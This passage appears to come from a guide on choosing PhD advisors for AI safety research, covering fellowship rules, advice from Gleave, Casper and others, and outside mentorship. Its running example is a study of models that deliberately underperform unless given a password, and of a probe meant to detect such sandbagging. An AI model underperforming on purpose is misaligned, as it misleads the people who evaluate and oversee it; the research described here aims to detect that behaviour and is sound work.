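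A hostile advisor thinks AI safety is science fiction, keeps the student off the shared machines, and will not accept the project as part of the thesis. The fellowship can pay for computing, since 200 hours on a rented GPU would cost about $600 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, but it can't make the advisor accept the project. The former student in Germany writes that if a supervisor hates an idea, the student probably won't pursue it, even if it is good. With a fellowship, the student could pursue it in the evenings but would still need a thesis on another topic.

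An indifferent but permissive advisor lets the project go ahead. A careful one may also improve it a good deal, for example by asking how often models fail on purpose. If they do so one time in a hundred, then 10,000 answers include 100 deliberate failures. The probe catches 90 of these but also flags 495 of the other 9,900 answers, so only 15% of the answers it flags are deliberate failures. An advisor can spot this problem without caring about safety, since the same arithmetic applies to spam filters and medical tests.

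This advisor is less likely to ask whether a model trained to fail without a password resembles one that learned to underperform on its own. If the two work differently inside, the probe could score perfectly in the paper and still miss the behaviour that worried the student. Reviewers at a machine learning conference might not ask either, and the student could build a respectable thesis on several such papers.

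An advisor who is interested in safety but has no expertise in it may well ask this at the first meeting, because they want the work to reduce a real danger. But they don't know which versions of the experiment other people have tried, or which experts disagree about what the results mean, so student and advisor may spend half a year rediscovering a known problem. The advisor at least has a reason to read the literature, so the supervision should improve over time. Their recommendation letter will be warm, but it may do little to persuade a safety team that has never heard of the advisor.

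For this project, a rigorous advisor with no interest in safety might be more useful than an enthusiastic one who would have missed the false alarms. Stephen Casper, also on the 2021 panel, thought students could prioritize finding an explicit safety supervisor too much over finding a good one. Casper added that many professors who work on neural networks or algorithmic justice already do relevant research without calling it safety. Casper did not have to make that choice in the end, having worked at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who is both a safety researcher and an established professor.

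### Gleave's case for a hands-off advisor

Gleave argues that a PhD is usually the best training for people who want to lead safety research, which means coming up with research ideas and deciding which are worth pursuing. One reason is that PhD students have more or less guaranteed funding for three to five years and, with a hands-off advisor, can work on "pretty much any research topic". Gleave thinks this is long enough to try at least two ambitious, risky lines of research. This description fits students with portable fellowships better than students who owe a particular piece of work to their advisor's funder.

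Wanting an advisor who leaves students alone conflicts somewhat with wanting frequent feedback on ideas. Gleave therefore recommends that new students look for close supervision, perhaps from a junior professor or a postdoc with time to spare, even if they have to work on somebody else's idea or a topic outside safety. After a year or two, he suggests, they should move to their own projects. This is sensible advice, but a fellow who follows it spends up to two years of a five-year award before making much use of the freedom it pays for.

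Gleave also warns that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety, unless other people in the programme care about the subject. Professors and students are rewarded for papers and jobs, which have little to do with real-world effects. Gleave suggests that students without colleagues who care about safety write up their best ideas in a page or two and show them to safety researchers, who can comment on how the work would reduce risk, and to other AI researchers, who can comment on whether it is feasible and technically interesting. In the example above, the safety researchers would probably have asked about the password and the other AI researchers about the false alarms.

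The former student in Germany is more pessimistic, writing that academics often react to an idea by asking whether it would make a popular paper, and that people outside the companies don't hear which safety problems are urgent. The former student concedes that this matters less for fundamental research, which nobody expects a company to use straight away.

One commenter on Gleave's essay thought it missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad research habits. The commenter listed poor methods of inference, writing that obscures its meaning, possessiveness about ideas and, in some cases, incentives to commit fraud. If a student's only possible advisor did not produce clear and honest research, the commenter thought almost any other job would prepare the student better.

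Gleave agreed that some laboratories put publishing above everything else, and advised students to read a professor's work closely and ask the current students hard questions. But Gleave argued that even a mediocre PhD teaches people to compare a method with a sensible baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report how uncertain the result is. Gleave often found these missing from safety research by people with neither a PhD nor close mentoring. Students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and reviewers. Most of the people Gleave had seen work under flawed advisors became fine researchers, though Gleave acknowledged that universities may simply have admitted people who would have done well anyway.

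Neither of them offered data, and their disagreement is about advisors who do poor research, which is separate from whether an advisor cares about AI risk. A student choosing between a careful computer vision professor and a careless safety enthusiast could use both arguments to justify choosing the computer vision professor.

### What an advisor's confirmation is worth

The Buterin fellowship requires confirmation from advisors, which screens out professors who refuse and forces a conversation about safety before the money arrives. The institute's postdoctoral fellowship goes further by requiring a professor to commit in writing to "mentor and support" the applicant, according to *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in Harvard University's list of funding opportunities. As of 2024, the PhD rule mentioned support but not mentoring, so an advisor could keep the promise without giving the student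 any guidance.

The most detailed public criticism of the rule comes from TsviBT, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, who commented on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024). The paper is a hiring study by MATS, which trains new safety researchers. TsviBT called the requirement extremely reasonable, even necessary, but thought, without being sure, that professors had an incentive to be dishonest if saying yes would bring them funding for a student.

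Professors have a large incentive to confirm their support. In the MIT example earlier, a fellowship saved the professor about $103,000 a year, and confirming support costs nothing. A professor who plans to spend little time on the student has even more reason to say yes, because supervision is the main burden the award doesn't relieve. But a neglected fellow can take the money elsewhere if another professor will have them. That gives the advisor some reason to keep the promise, although the threat of leaving weakens as the student gets closer to finishing.

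TsviBT knew roughly a dozen professors in the institute's directory at least slightly, and guessed that perhaps 1.5 of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work, counting David Krueger as 0.7. Another commenter who had looked through the directory would have recommended three or four of the professors if they agreed to the aims in advance, and found about ten more who were not obviously a bad idea. These are two people's impressions of professors they mostly did not know well, and TsviBT asked for better data.

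Both commenters were also applying a demanding standard for exploratory work. They meant looking for new approaches to the central problems of alignment, with little or no obligation to publish. The project with the password would not qualify. A professor who would refuse to supervise three years of open-ended theory might gladly help with that project, so the low numbers don't imply that most confirmations are worthless.

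TsviBT also complained that the fellowship asked applicants for a technical specification of their proposed research, which someone still looking for a new approach can't write. *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies* describes a general tension in philanthropy, in which some of the largest gains come from unfamiliar opportunities, but these are harder to evaluate and easier to game. A specification and a professor's word both reassure funders, but they also favour research that looks familiar.

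Ryan Kidd of MATS, a co-author of the hiring study, replied that funding a bright young person for three years without a plan sounded a lot like funding an exploratory PhD. He quoted Gleave's description of hands-off advisors, and thought that guaranteeing money in advance, as the Buterin fellowship does, reduced the danger of steering such students too much. TsviBT answered that this would work only for people who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their advisor and funder.

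Kidd also doubted whether unconditional stipends were right for young researchers who lacked mentoring, useful feedback, a support system and, where necessary, access to the most advanced models. Kidd and TsviBT disagree about how feedback affects unusual ideas. Kidd expects students to waste time without it, while TsviBT expects the usual kind of feedback to push them towards work that the field already rewards.

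The second commenter thought that paying for PhDs under almost all of the listed supervisors "seems nuts" for a funder who wants new approaches to the central problems, though a student might reasonably accept such a PhD for the stable income. The commenter found it easier to imagine a mathematics department being useful than a machine learning one. TsviBT proposed that funders tell students outright that journals, conferences and professors can't judge whether this kind of work has succeeded. That might stop a student worrying about the funder's opinion, but the university would still require a thesis that its examiners accept.

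The institute could keep the existing rule but learn more from it by asking professors how often they will meet the student, what computing they will provide and how many publications they expect before graduation. It could also ask fellows the same questions, in confidence, in their annual progress reports. Even then, a student who needs a recommendation letter from the advisor might hesitate to complain.

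### Studying where nobody works on safety

Pablo Moreno told the AI Safety Support panel that no one at Moreno's university really knew about AI safety. Moreno's main advice was still to find a good supervisor, because good support helps prevent burnout. The next priority was a supervisor who was open to new topics and willing to let students go to safety camps and conferences, where they could meet other researchers. Moreno suggested asking a professor's current students how much freedom they had.

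Moreno recommended that students who could not write a safety thesis choose a supervisor who could teach them useful skills, such as working with large language models. Hammond knew several people doing AI PhDs this way who hoped to move into safety later. Open Philanthropy's fellowship would have allowed this, but the Buterin fellowship would not.

Students can also describe the same project in a way that suits the professor. Freedman advised them to read a professor's recent papers and present their own interests as an extension of that work. Casper thought students should be as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence. The project with the password, for instance, could interest a professor who studies why test scores are misleading.

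This is honest as long as the project really answers both questions. Trouble may come a year later, when the student proposes a follow-up that matters only for safety and the advisor sees no point in it. A Buterin fellow has less room to be vague about the subject, because of what the advisor has to confirm.

By 2021, Freedman had noticed that laboratories that did not specialise in safety were becoming more accepting of safety work. Freedman had applied to top American programmes a few years earlier because they were doing safety-relevant research, but was no longer sure that this would be necessary.

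The former student in Germany left after becoming unhappy, unproductive and unconvinced that the research would have any effect. Likely causes in the account include long projects with little feedback and supervisors who may not know a student's area. The writer warns that some of the advice is second-hand and may not apply outside Germany. It is therefore hard to say how much a more interested supervisor would have helped. The panel is biased the other way, because all four speakers were still doing their PhDs and had agreed to encourage others.

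### Where else to get help

A co-advisor at the same university can supply most of what is missing. They can meet the student regularly, judge whether a result matters, write an informed recommendation letter and sit on the thesis committee. Several of the Berkeley fellows had a co-advisor like this, but it is only possible if the university has a suitable professor. A co-advisor from elsewhere usually has no vote on the thesis. The student may also have to satisfy two advisors who want different papers.

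Mentors outside the university are easier to reach than they used to be. Casper had written two papers with someone without ever meeting them in person. But it is hard to find a mentor with enough time. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the field has a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. An outside mentor gets no credit from a university for supervising and can stop whenever they become busy. They can still write a strong recommendation letter, which a safety team may trust more than one from a professor it doesn't know.

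The Buterin fellowship offers introductions as well as money. Cynthia Chen and Zhijing Jin, both fellows in the 2022 class, wrote that fellows would be invited to workshops with other researchers. The Future of Life Institute still lists virtual and in-person events among the fellowship's benefits. A workshop is a good place to meet a mentor, but the fellow then has to arrange regular meetings, such as one every fortnight.

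A student could also keep the permissive advisor and spend part of the year near other safety researchers. Kidd mentioned shared offices in Berkeley, Boston and London. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* gives the same advice to students whose institution turns out to be a bad environment, and also suggests visiting other academic laboratories. This would give the student the missing colleagues, who would probably ask about details of the work.

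The fellowship can pay for such a visit, but Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* lists travel and computing as uses of the same $10,000 fund. If two months in Berkeley cost $7,000 with flights, the remaining $3,000 would rent one GPU for about six weeks. The advisor also has to agree to the absence. A student looking for an entirely new approach may find that the people there are all testing language models.

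Short research fellowships add structure and a named mentor. MATS's ten-week programme in summer 2025 fit easily into a university's summer break and offered research, talks and workshops among safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship is longer, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. It provides a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. Fellows can take part remotely or use desks in Berkeley at Constellation, a non-profit that supports safety research.

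OpenAI expects each fellow to finish a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or a dataset, in just under five months. It lists safety evaluation among its priorities and prefers empirical research, so the project with the password would suit it well. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they could run more tests but couldn't train a probe on the internal activations of OpenAI's best model. A student would also have to combine the fellowship with a full autumn term or take leave, and the advisor could still decide that the resulting paper didn't belong in the thesis.

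Applicants also needed letters of reference. Students with a hostile advisor have the most to gain from such a programme, but they may have to get their letters from somebody else. Buterin fellows have another reason to be careful, because the award's donation clause applies to later jobs at OpenAI. It is unclear how the institute would treat a few months on an OpenAI stipend during a PhD, so a fellow should ask before applying.

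Changing advisor is the only remedy that can replace everything an advisor provides, from weekly meetings to the signature on the thesis, but it also takes the most time. The student must find a willing professor and may have to abandon half-finished work. Future employers may also wonder why there is no letter from the first advisor. Switching is easier in the first two years than in the fourth.

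Avoiding the problem is easier still. Gleave tells applicants to find out how good a potential advisor is at research and mentoring, how interested they are in safety, and how freely their students choose projects. The former student in Germany says applicants should also ask whether the professor already has a plan for them and tends to reject students' ideas. Current and former students can answer most of these questions, and former students have less to lose by being candid.

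Some students should leave their PhD. Before starting, the former student in Germany had decided to reconsider the PhD later. That made it easier to quit, which the former student thinks many more people should do. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also describes leaving as a real option, but warns that it may upset the advisor and harm the wider safety community. A professor who feels let down might well refuse the next safety student, even one who brings a fellowship.
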